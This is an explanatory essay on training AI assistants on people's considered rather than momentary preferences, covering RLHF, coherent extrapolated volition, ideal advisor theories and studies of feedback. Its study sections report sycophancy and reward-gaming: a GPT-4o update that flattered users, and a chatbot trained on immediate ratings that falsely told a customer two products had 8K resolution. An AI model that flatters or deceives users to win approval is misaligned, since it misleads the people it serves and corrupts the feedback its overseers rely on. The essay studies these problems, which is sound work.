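# Training AI on a Person's Considered Preferences, and What to Do When the Considered Person Is Undecided

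## What people choose and what they would choose on reflection

Developers train AI assistants partly on what people choose. A person picks one of two answers or presses a thumbs-up button under a reply, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce answers like the ones people chose. These are *momentary choices*, meaning what a person picks, clicks, approves or asks for without further thought. A *considered preference* is what the same person would prefer after getting relevant information and reflecting carefully. The two usually agree. Someone who asks for tomorrow's train times would still want them after thinking it over. But people also approve advice that they come to regret, and some researchers propose that in those cases an assistant should serve the considered preference.

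Training an AI on a person's considered preferences requires a definition of the considered version of that person and a way to get evidence about preferences the person has not yet formed. It also requires a rule for what the assistant does when careful reflection leaves the person undecided.

### The two boxes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simple example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

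Yudkowsky gives several explanations of why handing Fred box A would fail to help him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it and would have been happier with box B. He will look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess about which box that was. If he had known the one relevant fact, he would have asked for box B. This case is easy because all of these tests support giving him box B, but they are different tests and can conflict. For example, a person may be happier with an outcome and still judge, looking back, that it was the wrong thing to choose.

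A friend who knows what Fred wants must also decide what to do about it. The friend could tell him, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. Only some of these leave the choice with Fred. Yudkowsky built a much larger proposal on this example, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree.

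### How an assistant learns from choices

Developers usually train models on people's choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect human comparisons of its outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score. Then they train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

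The reward model connects scores to choices through a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person picks A is one half. If A scores one point higher, the probability is about 0.73, and a three-point lead makes it about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For each recorded comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the person picked. When the model assigns A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picked A and about 1.31 if the person picked B. The fitting procedure adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty over all comparisons.

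The formula assumes that every answer has some underlying strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. It has no term for what the person knew, how long they looked, or whether they would stand by the choice next week, and careless and careful choices look the same in the data.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Many developers also train on synthetic data generated from written principles. A fault in people's momentary choices therefore does not automatically carry over to the finished assistant, but it still can, as OpenAI found in 2025.

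### Why the two come apart

Fred lacks a fact, but haste can produce the same kind of gap even when no fact is missing. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see a much simpler way after another week of thinking. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives a more everyday example of a student looking for video lectures for a thesis. A site that recommends videos by clicks and likes relies on quick judgements, and a lecture that looks useful at first glance may turn out to be full of errors. The student would rather have the verdict of someone who had tracked down the lecturer's sources.

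Weakness of will is a different case. A man who has decided to stop gambling asks his assistant at midnight to reopen his betting account. He has all the relevant facts and has had months to think. He might even say, while asking, that he will regret it in the morning.

People have some desires that they do not want to have. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Finally, a person's wishes may contradict each other, which Yudkowsky calls "muddle". For example, someone might not want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but complain indignantly if he did not, so neither outcome would satisfy him.

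In most of these cases, something keeps a person from choosing what they already prefer. But psychologists have long argued that people often have no existing preference and construct one when asked, from whatever considerations are in view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI training. People choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when the same treatment is described as having a "10% mortality rate". They also sometimes choose one option in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score when rating both on a scale. Some answers reflect no preference at all, and survey researchers call these non-attitudes. In a classic 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues the same people's answers at different times were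 only weakly related.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's preferences to be stable when one answer is plainly better than the other. The instability is mostly in value-laden questions, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral. When they dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping any group of raters will overturn some close votes, so that figure overstates how many verdicts reflected no stable preference, but it is still too large to ignore.

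People may not recognise their own answers. In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when the experimenters had swapped their stated preferences. Reward models absorbed the resulting instability in the labels, but the standard evaluation metrics did not visibly change. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that such judgements are better understood as survey answers, partly shaped by the interface, than as observations of stable preferences.

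This matters for serving a person's considered preferences. Fred already wants the diamond and is only mistaken about where it is, so information can bring out his preference. But if a preference forms only when someone asks, reflection may have to create it, and it is less obvious that there is a right answer to reach.

### What happens when approval becomes the target

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then ran on. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting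 flattery. Before release, some expert testers had thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Because the update changed several things at once, the outcome doesn't show how much damage the ratings did alone.

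Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *RLHS*. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using another language model to play the customer and judge the service. The judge rated one version as soon as the conversation ended and the other after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. Two hundred people then shopped with one chatbot or the other. Each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn the products' features only by asking. They rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

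| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

True utility here is 1 for buying the cheapest product that meets the requirement, less for a more expensive one that also meets it, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for a product that fails the requirement. The two chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly the same. Liang and colleagues explain the result by saying that immediate ratings depend on what the customer expects at the end of the chat, which depends on what the chatbot has just told them, so a chatbot can get a high rating by raising false hopes. In one simulated conversation, a model trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

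This is strong evidence, but about the easiest kind of gap. The experimenters gave each shopper a requirement and hid a fact about the product, so the study is the two-box case with televisions. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary use, which is messier. It followed eight people's daily chatbot use for two weeks and collected 71 pairs of ratings, the second made an average of about 44 hours after the first. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another read several papers after a conversation and raised the ratings for accuracy and relevance. The study had only eight participants, and trust was the only one of five measures to reach significance (p = 0.045), so it is better evidence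 that later ratings can be collected than that they generally fall.

Approval can also rise while judgement gets worse, without the person finding out. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one became about 25% surer that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet in all three experiments, people rated the flattering replies as better and trusted their source more, so their approval gave no sign of these effects. Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants again a month later, so the results cannot show that they would have withdrawn their approval.

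The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. The team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

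Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, with remarks like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of such regret got far fewer thumbs-up than the baseline. But ratings stayed above the baseline where users had apparently taken on false beliefs and acted on them. Approval dropped when people noticed that something had gone wrong, and most of those with false beliefs never noticed. Sharma and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since users may simply like to defer, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. A preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also did not push responses much in either direction on their test prompts, so more careful training won't necessarily reproduce the bias in raw thumbs data.

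### Ana's offer

Ana has an offer of a better job in another city, and the employer wants an answer by Friday. Her elderly father lives with her and manages less by himself than he did a year ago. An AI assistant sorts her incoming mail, drafts replies and can send them.

On Tuesday night, after a bad day at work, Ana tells the assistant to draft a letter accepting the job. She likes the draft and gives it a thumbs-up. On Wednesday, after dinner with her father, she tells the assistant to hold the letter. Both instructions are momentary choices, and each is a flawed guide to what she would choose on reflection. She was tired on Tuesday. The assistant has already sorted a message from the employer about working from home two days a week, but she hasn't opened it yet. Her answer may also depend on whether she is asked "Do you want this job?" or "Do you want to leave your father?", though both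 questions are about the same move.

An assistant that aims at Ana's considered preference would look past Tuesday and Wednesday and predict what she would want with all the facts and enough time. Better evidence about Ana should improve that prediction, provided there is something to predict. In Fred's case, the diamond's location settles which box he wants, but there may be nothing that settles which city Ana wants. She could read every message, talk to her father and think for a month, and still neither prefer one city to the other nor find them equally good. Philosophers and economists call such preferences incomplete. If hers are incomplete in this way, an assistant that put a 60% probability on "accept" as her considered preference would be estimating something that does not exist.

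## How the considered version of a person is defined

To predict what Ana would want with all the facts and enough time, an assistant needs to know which imagined Ana that means. One version of her has only read her mail. Another knows how the next ten years would go in each city, and a third has also shed the parts of her character that she dislikes. These versions may disagree about the job. A definition of her considered preference must therefore specify an *idealisation procedure*, the steps that lead from the actual Ana to an imagined one, her *idealised self*. Whoever writes the procedure must decide which facts about her go in, what to change, and what comes out, such as a single choice, some advice or a ranking of every possible outcome.

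### From desires to advice

Philosophers worked on such procedures long before anyone thought of training an AI on the results, because they wanted to know what makes something good for a person. The simplest answer is that a thing is good for you if you desire it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers complicated this answer in response to counterexamples. Someone may desire a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so the definition should refer to what they would desire if they were fully informed about it. They would also need to know about the alternatives, understand what they learned, and experience the things that can't be judged any other way. A person who met all these conditions may be very different from the actual one. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving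 difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to spend the evening on a theorem is a poor guide to what would be good for the labourer.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by treating the informed self as an advisor. Philosophers call views of this kind ideal advisor theories. Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A+ knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no mistakes about how to achieve a goal. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want or seek it, supposing A+ were about to be in A's actual condition.

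In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He craves milk, a familiar drink that he hopes will settle his stomach. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie feels miserable because he is dehydrated, and that milk would worsen the dehydration. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find drinking clear fluids instead. Taking this into account, he would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids.

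What A+ wants for A can differ from what A+ wants for himself. A+ already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but he would want the less informed A to seek it. For example, an idealised Ana already knows what the employer's message says and has no reason to open it, but she would still want the actual Ana to open it. An assistant that copied the idealised Ana's wishes for herself would leave the message unread.

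Railton admits that A+ may be unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being A. He compares this to a measurement that disturbs the thing measured, and notes that even asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences. He also needs the procedure to give fairly definite answers. We can often say how one new belief would change someone's desires, and Railton suggests that a long series of these small steps could lead to A+. This works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the final result, which he calls a big "if".

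Shemmer adds that the adviser needs some standard for giving advice. If the adviser wants leisure for himself and hard work for the actual person, he may only enjoy seeing the actual person suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and "good for someone" is the phrase being defined. Shemmer proposes instead that the adviser must be able to justify the advice, at least to someone the actual person has reason to trust. If the informed self converts to a religion that the facts permit but do not require, he may want the actual person to convert too, but the actual person could reasonably refuse. An idealised Ana might come to care more about her career than the facts require. Under Shemmer's rule, that change alone would not justify advising the actual Ana to take the job.

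### The clauses of CEV

Yudkowsky calls his idealisation procedure a "dynamic". He jokes that someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, read wishes into its waving leaves and call the result Fred's extrapolated volition. The name guarantees nothing, so the details of the procedure matter. He gives them in a list of conditions that begins with "if we knew more, thought faster".

*Knew more* means correcting a person's mistaken beliefs and filling in missing ones. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. There isn't any, but there is lemonade. You imagine what your friend would ask for if they knew what was there, and bring the lemonade.

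*Thought faster* covers thinking for longer and thinking better, even with a larger brain. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. This could happen even if they were right about everything the Capulets did, because they had not considered the argument before.

The clause *were more the people we wished we were* changes the person's desires and character. Arbital gives the example of someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes their motive is pure goodness. If they saw a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind. The clause can settle a question that facts leave open. Yudkowsky suggests that a person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.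 It can also make many answers uncertain at once, because someone who doesn't know what kind of person to become will be unsure about everything that depends on it. If Ana wishes she were both more ambitious and more devoted to her father, an assistant can't work out which city she would choose by imagining her as more the person she wishes she were.

The phrase *had grown up farther together* adds other people. People's views develop through contact with others, so Yudkowsky does not want to know what someone would decide alone in a padded cell. For Ana, this would include the conversations she would have with her father. Yudkowsky also allows the procedure to leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. That seems sensible, but someone then has to decide which influences count.

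The clause *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* is meant to make the procedure settle whether Fred would want a particular desire to count before it works out what he wants. The gambler who asks his assistant to reopen his betting account at midnight would presumably want that craving left out. A companion clause, *interpreted as we wish that interpreted*, allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Some version of the person still has to make these choices, and the designers have to choose an initial procedure. Yudkowsky hopes that a satisfactory procedure could find a better one, but he concedes that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different procedures, each best by its own standard.

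### Distance

The more a procedure changes someone, the harder it may be for them to recognise the result as their own wish. Yudkowsky calls this *distance*, and measures it by how hard it would be to explain the result to the present self and how firm the steps towards it were. A person's actual decision is at distance zero. They would readily accept a short-distance result once it was explained, as Fred would accept box B. A medium-distance result would seem obvious to them only after extended education and argument. A long-distance result would be incomprehensible to the present self.

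The considered version of a person can be very distant from the person today. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks him what the code of a safe AI should look like. Years of education might produce a Fred who could write the code, but today's Fred might not recognise that man, and slightly different educations would produce Freds who wrote different code. Some of the wishes Fred has today still apply to AI. He would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

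Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend should extrapolate a person's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's own good. He makes an exception for a hugely powerful AI, which he compares to a genie. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it on Fred's orders would not have helped him. An assistant that handles Ana's mail has neither a genie's power nor its insight, so the rule for friends fits it better.

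Distance also matters more for some kinds of advice than for others. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our incomprehensibly distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He later moved this rule out of the starting procedure because he feared it would make the procedure too hard to improve. The idea is still useful for an assistant, since an uncertain prediction about Ana may justify giving a warning but not sending her letter.

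### One person and all of humanity

Yudkowsky defined coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for humanity as a whole. Two further clauses limit it to matters on which people's extrapolated wishes *converge* and *cohere*. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. According to Arbital, nearly everyone would, on reflection, probably want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

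Yudkowsky considered an AI that would give each person their own extrapolated wish, but rejected it as a starting point because the programmers would have to write the rules for conflicts between people's wishes, and nobody could correct those rules later. Humanity might still choose such an arrangement for itself later. This argument is about a superintelligence that sets the rules for everyone, but Ana's assistant works among laws and institutions that people can change, so a version of CEV for one person can do without Yudkowsky's solution.

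The personal version also avoids an objection that Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues raise in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They reject the idea that society has a hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse. In their view, people who really do want different things live together by having ways to resolve conflicts. An assistant can serve Ana's considered preference without assuming that anyone else shares it.

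But Ana's own preferences may conflict. Arbital describes someone who would pick onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No ranking fits all three choices. A helper could let this person choose from all three toppings at once, or work out which they would enjoy most. It could also predict what they would want after learning that their preferences run in a circle. If that prediction varied wildly with how someone explained the circle, the helper could go back to one of the simpler methods. All of these methods are reasonable for pizza, where a wrong guess does little harm, but they might give different answers in a decision about a job and an elderly father.

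### Can anyone be fully informed?

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati, two of the best-known critics of ideal advisor theories, doubt that full information makes sense even for one person. In 1994 Sobel raised four objections, which also apply to the personal version of CEV. The first is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there is a different idealised self for every moment of a life. The fully informed version of Ana at 40 may disagree with the fully informed version of Ana at 60. Picking one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading off their views.

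Sobel also argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can spoil their judgement of another. Someone who has spent decades in a monastery, for example, cannot then experience life as a stockbroker as someone without that past would. The idealised self would therefore have to live each life in turn with no memory of the others, then get all the memories back at the end. Sobel objects that remembering a life from such a changed outlook may be very different from living it, so the memories may not support a fair comparison. He adds that the process might drive the person mad. Requiring the idealised self to be sane may not help, because a person who could stay sane through the process might be too unlike the original to speak for them.

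People can often judge a life without living it, which weakens these objections. Someone who had been addicted to heroin might recommend it, and few people would want that recommendation to count. Ana can learn a lot about living in another city from people who have moved there, but they can't tell her how she would feel about her father after a year away, and her decision may depend on that.

Sobel's remaining objection is that the idealised self, accustomed to its own perfection, might think the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might view their own life after a severe brain injury. Railton tells the idealised self to imagine being in the actual person's position, but this does not always help. Suppose that A's strongest desire is to die if his mind ever becomes weaker than it was. A's mind has not declined, but becoming A would be a steep decline for A+, his idealised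 self, so A+ would want to die if he were in A's position.

The philosopher Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. As Shemmer summarises it, she and Sobel argue that comparing different lives properly would require holding conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do. Rosati also asks why the actual person should care what their idealised self wants. Ana could accept the prediction and reply that the woman in it isn't her. Rosati is not sure how strong this objection is. She thinks the idealised self could still have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person want a better-informed view. By that test, Ana has more reason to listen to a version of herself who knows how the move would affect her father, which is what worries her, than to one who has lived a thousand lives.

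### A parliament of selves

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson defended CEV against Sobel's objections in 2013. They argued that Sobel was criticizing theories of what a person's good *is*, which must give the right answer in every case. CEV for one person only has to help an AI estimate that good, so some errors are tolerable. They suggested simulating many versions of a person, starting from different times of life and following different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament that votes and makes deals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a similar parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is true.

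A parliament can combine many voices, so no member has to live every life or undergo amnesia, and Sobel's worries about memory and madness no longer apply in their original form. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that other problems remain. Members might still look down on ordinary lives, and none of them could compare their own life with all the others. If most paths led to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad. Simulations detailed enough to be accurate might themselves deserve moral concern.

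The choice of members can also decide the result. Suppose that 80% of the Anas who took the job would recommend taking it, and 80% of those who stayed would recommend staying. A parliament of 100 with equal numbers of each would split 50–50. With 60 members who took the job, it would vote 56 to 44 for going. With only 40, it would vote 56 to 44 for staying. The actual Ana is the same in each case, and she has not yet followed either path, so her own history does not determine how many members of each kind there should be.

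The rules for bargaining matter too. In Bostrom's original version, members negotiate knowing that if talks fail, a randomly chosen member will decide everything. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page agreeing with Thomas Cederborg that this gives dangerous power to anyone who truly wants to do harm. If one member in a hundred would create an outcome 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good, the risk cancels any gain the others could hope for, and they will concede almost anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity, but the same problem could arise in a parliament of selves if it included a version of Ana who hates what she has become.

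A parliament is therefore a reasonable way to find out how much Ana's possible selves disagree, but a much weaker way to settle the disagreement, because the answer may depend on how the seats are allocated.

### Why idealise at all?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should prefer the idealised self's wishes to the actual person's. We trust an accurate watch over a faulty one because the time doesn't depend on what either watch shows. If what is good for Ana were likewise independent of her attitudes, a better-informed Ana would be more likely to get it right. But many ideal advisor theorists think a person's attitudes determine what is good for them. If so, the idealised Ana has no independent truth to discover, and it is unclear why her attitudes should count for more than Ana's current ones. Enoch suspected that theorists idealise mainly to avoid embarrassing results,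 such as the conclusion that it is good for someone to drink poison they mistake for water.

A partial reply is that desires are about things in the world. Fred wants the diamond, and its location doesn't depend on his attitudes. Telling him where it is helps him get what he already wants. This justifies correcting his beliefs, but it doesn't obviously justify giving him a new character or a larger brain.

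Railton has his own answer, because he does not think that the adviser's wishes make anything good. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and Lonnie-Plus wants them for him because of those same facts. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist would give a certain event a probability of one fifth because the laws of physics make that its probability, and the physicist's opinion has no effect on how likely the event is.

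Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, replies that this works for Lonnie because the fluids are a means to health, which he already wants, but that it is harder to explain things people value for their own sake. David is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If the festival is good for him because he already loves music, then his good depends on his present attitudes after all. If only the idealised David would love music, it is unclear what the actual David would get out of going. And if only the idealised David can tell, the theory is circular, because it explains David's good by what he himself would think good. Railton can answer part of this, since he counts a person's ability to acquire new tastes among the relevant facts. On his view, David has a reason to go if he would come to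 love the music once he got there, but not if he would first have to become someone else.

Another, more personal reason to idealise is that people often want their choices to survive reflection. Someone who wonders whether they really want something is usually worried that they know too little about it or have been carried away. Learning that they would still want it with full information would ease that worry. This reason does not require an independent truth about value, but it supports only as much idealisation as the person would accept. Ana, for example, may want her assistant to correct her factual mistakes but not change her character.

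### A formal definition

Even with all its clauses, CEV is far from an exact specification. In 2012 Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, published a mathematical version of a similar idea. Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*, in which designers specify a process for working out what is valuable instead of listing valuable things.

The input to Christiano's procedure is a large amount of data about one person's brain. Many possible computer programs would reproduce that data, and the definition gives shorter programs more weight. Together, these programs define how the person would respond to situations that never occurred. The next step places this mathematical model of the person in an imaginary environment with unlimited time and computing power, where the person could study, run simulations and consult others. In the end the person writes down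 a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number. The AI's goal is to choose the action *a* with the highest expected score:

choose *a* to maximise E[U(outcome of *a*)].

Nobody ever runs the process. For the AI, U is like a distant digit of pi. It has a definite value, and the AI can reason about that value without calculating it. For example, the AI could be confident that the person would not write a function that rewards killing everyone, long before it knew the function's finer details.

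The definition is precise, but it can pick out the wrong thing. A short program might match the recorded data and then behave quite unlike the person in such strange surroundings. Even an accurate model might go mad or drift far from the person's present values during an almost endless period of thought. The output is also a problem, because a utility function must give one of any two outcomes a higher number or give both the same number. If Ana, after all that thought, neither preferred one city nor found the two equally good, she could not express that in a utility function. She could write a function that favours letting the actual Ana decide, but even that function would have to rank the actual Ana's two possible decisions or score them equally.

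### CEV as a target in 2026

Recent papers tend to keep Yudkowsky's distinction between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection, but question whether reflection leads to one answer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define a unique, unchanging target. Even after designers choose a target for an AI, people's behaviour is incomplete evidence of it, and the target may change. Moving could itself change what Ana wants, so even if an assistant predicted her considered preference correctly on Friday, that preference might be different a year later.

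Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree with Yudkowsky that AI should aim at something better than the preferences people reveal in the moment. They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since its final test is always what someone would want. They propose a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they think almost any set of goals needs to succeed. Accuracy and competence are already part of CEV, because working out what a person would want if they knew more requires getting the facts right.

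The proposals differ on honesty. An AI that aimed only at good results might learn that false confidence helps people train for a marathon, or that leaving out part of the truth gets them to abandon a doomed business. If their idealised selves approved, an AI following CEV would deceive them. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the deception even then. Ana's assistant could not hide the employer's message, even if it correctly predicted that she would one day be grateful. This rule makes the assistant safer, because it could be wrong about her gratitude and she would have no chance to correct it. But the floor does not help with the choice between the two cities, since both are compatible with honesty and the law, and Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs to people's own values.

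In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, focus more on who sets the goal. They want AI to support human flourishing, but they do not assume that everyone's idea of it would develop into one coherent whole. They separate guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that someone else defines or enforces on the user's behalf. Some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others may choose one that holds them to their long-term aims. Ana could tell her assistant to keep any letter she writes late at night until morning. If it then overruled her on Tuesday, it would be following an instruction she had actually given, and it would not need to work out what a perfectly informed version of her would say.

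## How a model can be trained on considered judgements

Ana's rule about late-night letters covers only the cases she thought of in advance. In every other case, an assistant that aims at her considered preference has to learn it from data, and the idealised Ana does not exist and cannot provide any. Researchers have tried several substitutes, from answers people give after a few minutes' work to simulations of a particular person. Each is easier to collect than a considered preference but differs from it in some way.

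### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Careful judgements take too long to collect by the million. Finding the errors in a video lecture, for example, might take someone five hours of fact-checking. Evans and colleagues proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then training a model on both to predict the slow ones. A person's first guess often helps predict their final answer, and so do other people's answers to the same question.

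They tried this on two tasks. In the estimation task, people gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another (for example, that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg) without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, 60 more to change it, and 180 more to change it again, so the slow answer came after at most 255 seconds. In the political task, people judged whether a public statement, usually by an American politician, was true. They could search the web, and the three stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements in all.

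The model had to predict the probability that a particular person would give at the slow stage. Its error is the mean squared difference between its predictions and the slow judgements that the researchers held back for testing. On the estimation task, always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.138. The best method was a regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question and followed how they changed over time. Its error was 0.098 when the training data included all the remaining slow judgements. When Evans and colleagues hid all but about 3% of those, the error rose to 0.114, so the method kept about 60% of its advantage over predicting 50%. On the political task, the advantage was small even with all the slow judgements. The error was 0.123 with all of them and 0.127 with about 3%, compared with 0.137 for always predicting 50%.

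Using fewer slow judgements therefore worked to some extent, but Evans and colleagues warned that their dataset had serious limitations and was probably a poor test of the idea. Extra time improved people's accuracy less than they had hoped, which left little for a model to learn about the effect of further thought. They also struggled to distinguish differences between people from noise, and could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally accurate. The regression that performed best also did not take into account who was answering. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models of 2018 to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. This last problem has probably eased, because today's language models have much more information about subjects such as whales and politicians.

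The models in the test also usually had to predict someone's slow judgement without seeing that person's first reaction, which is the evidence that would help most with Ana. To keep the training and test data apart, the researchers removed each person's medium-speed answer to every test question and, four times out of five, their quick answer too.

Both tasks have correct answers, and careful thought tends to bring people closer to them. Evans and colleagues point out that the method doesn't require this. They started a third task, in which researchers judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but got too little data from volunteers. On questions of that kind, the prediction that minimises squared error is an average, which can hide whether a person would end up certain or torn. Suppose Ana is equally likely to end up certain that she should accept the job or certain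 that she should decline it, depending on how her week goes. The best prediction is 50%, the same as if she were sure to end up torn and say "50%".

Liang and colleagues' hindsight training for a shopping chatbot gets later judgements from simulated outcomes instead. This works for choosing a television, because a simulator can check whether the product has 8K resolution. For Ana, it would have to simulate a year in another city and how she felt about it, which is most of the information the assistant lacked.

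### Reflection in dialogue

Evans and colleagues gave people time to think but no help with their thinking. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that asks people about their reasons and uses the conversation to predict their judgements. In the first study, participants watched simulated agents in a small grid of orchards, where each agent owned one orchard. They judged whether the main agent behaved respectfully as it collected apples and rubbish. Few people already have a view about what counts as respectful in that setting, so most participants had to form one.

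The procedure has two loops. Steps 2 to 4 help the person form a view, and steps 5 and 6 look for cases that the model still can't predict.

1. The system sorts recordings of the agent's behaviour into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical recording from each group. This gives the person a varied sample.
2. The person says whether the agent behaved respectfully in each recording, and why.
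3. A language model reads these comments, guesses which features the person is relying on, and suggests others to consider.
4. The person responds to the guesses and suggestions. If this changes their view, they return to step 2 and revise their comments. They move on when they confirm that their view is stable.
5. The system takes a second set of recordings. For each one, a language model reads the whole conversation and gives a probability p1 for the label "respectful" and p0 for "disrespectful". The system calculates the uncertainty, U = 1 − |p1 − p0|, and asks the person about the recording with the highest U.
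6. The system adds the answer to the conversation and repeats step 5 until the highest U falls below a chosen threshold.

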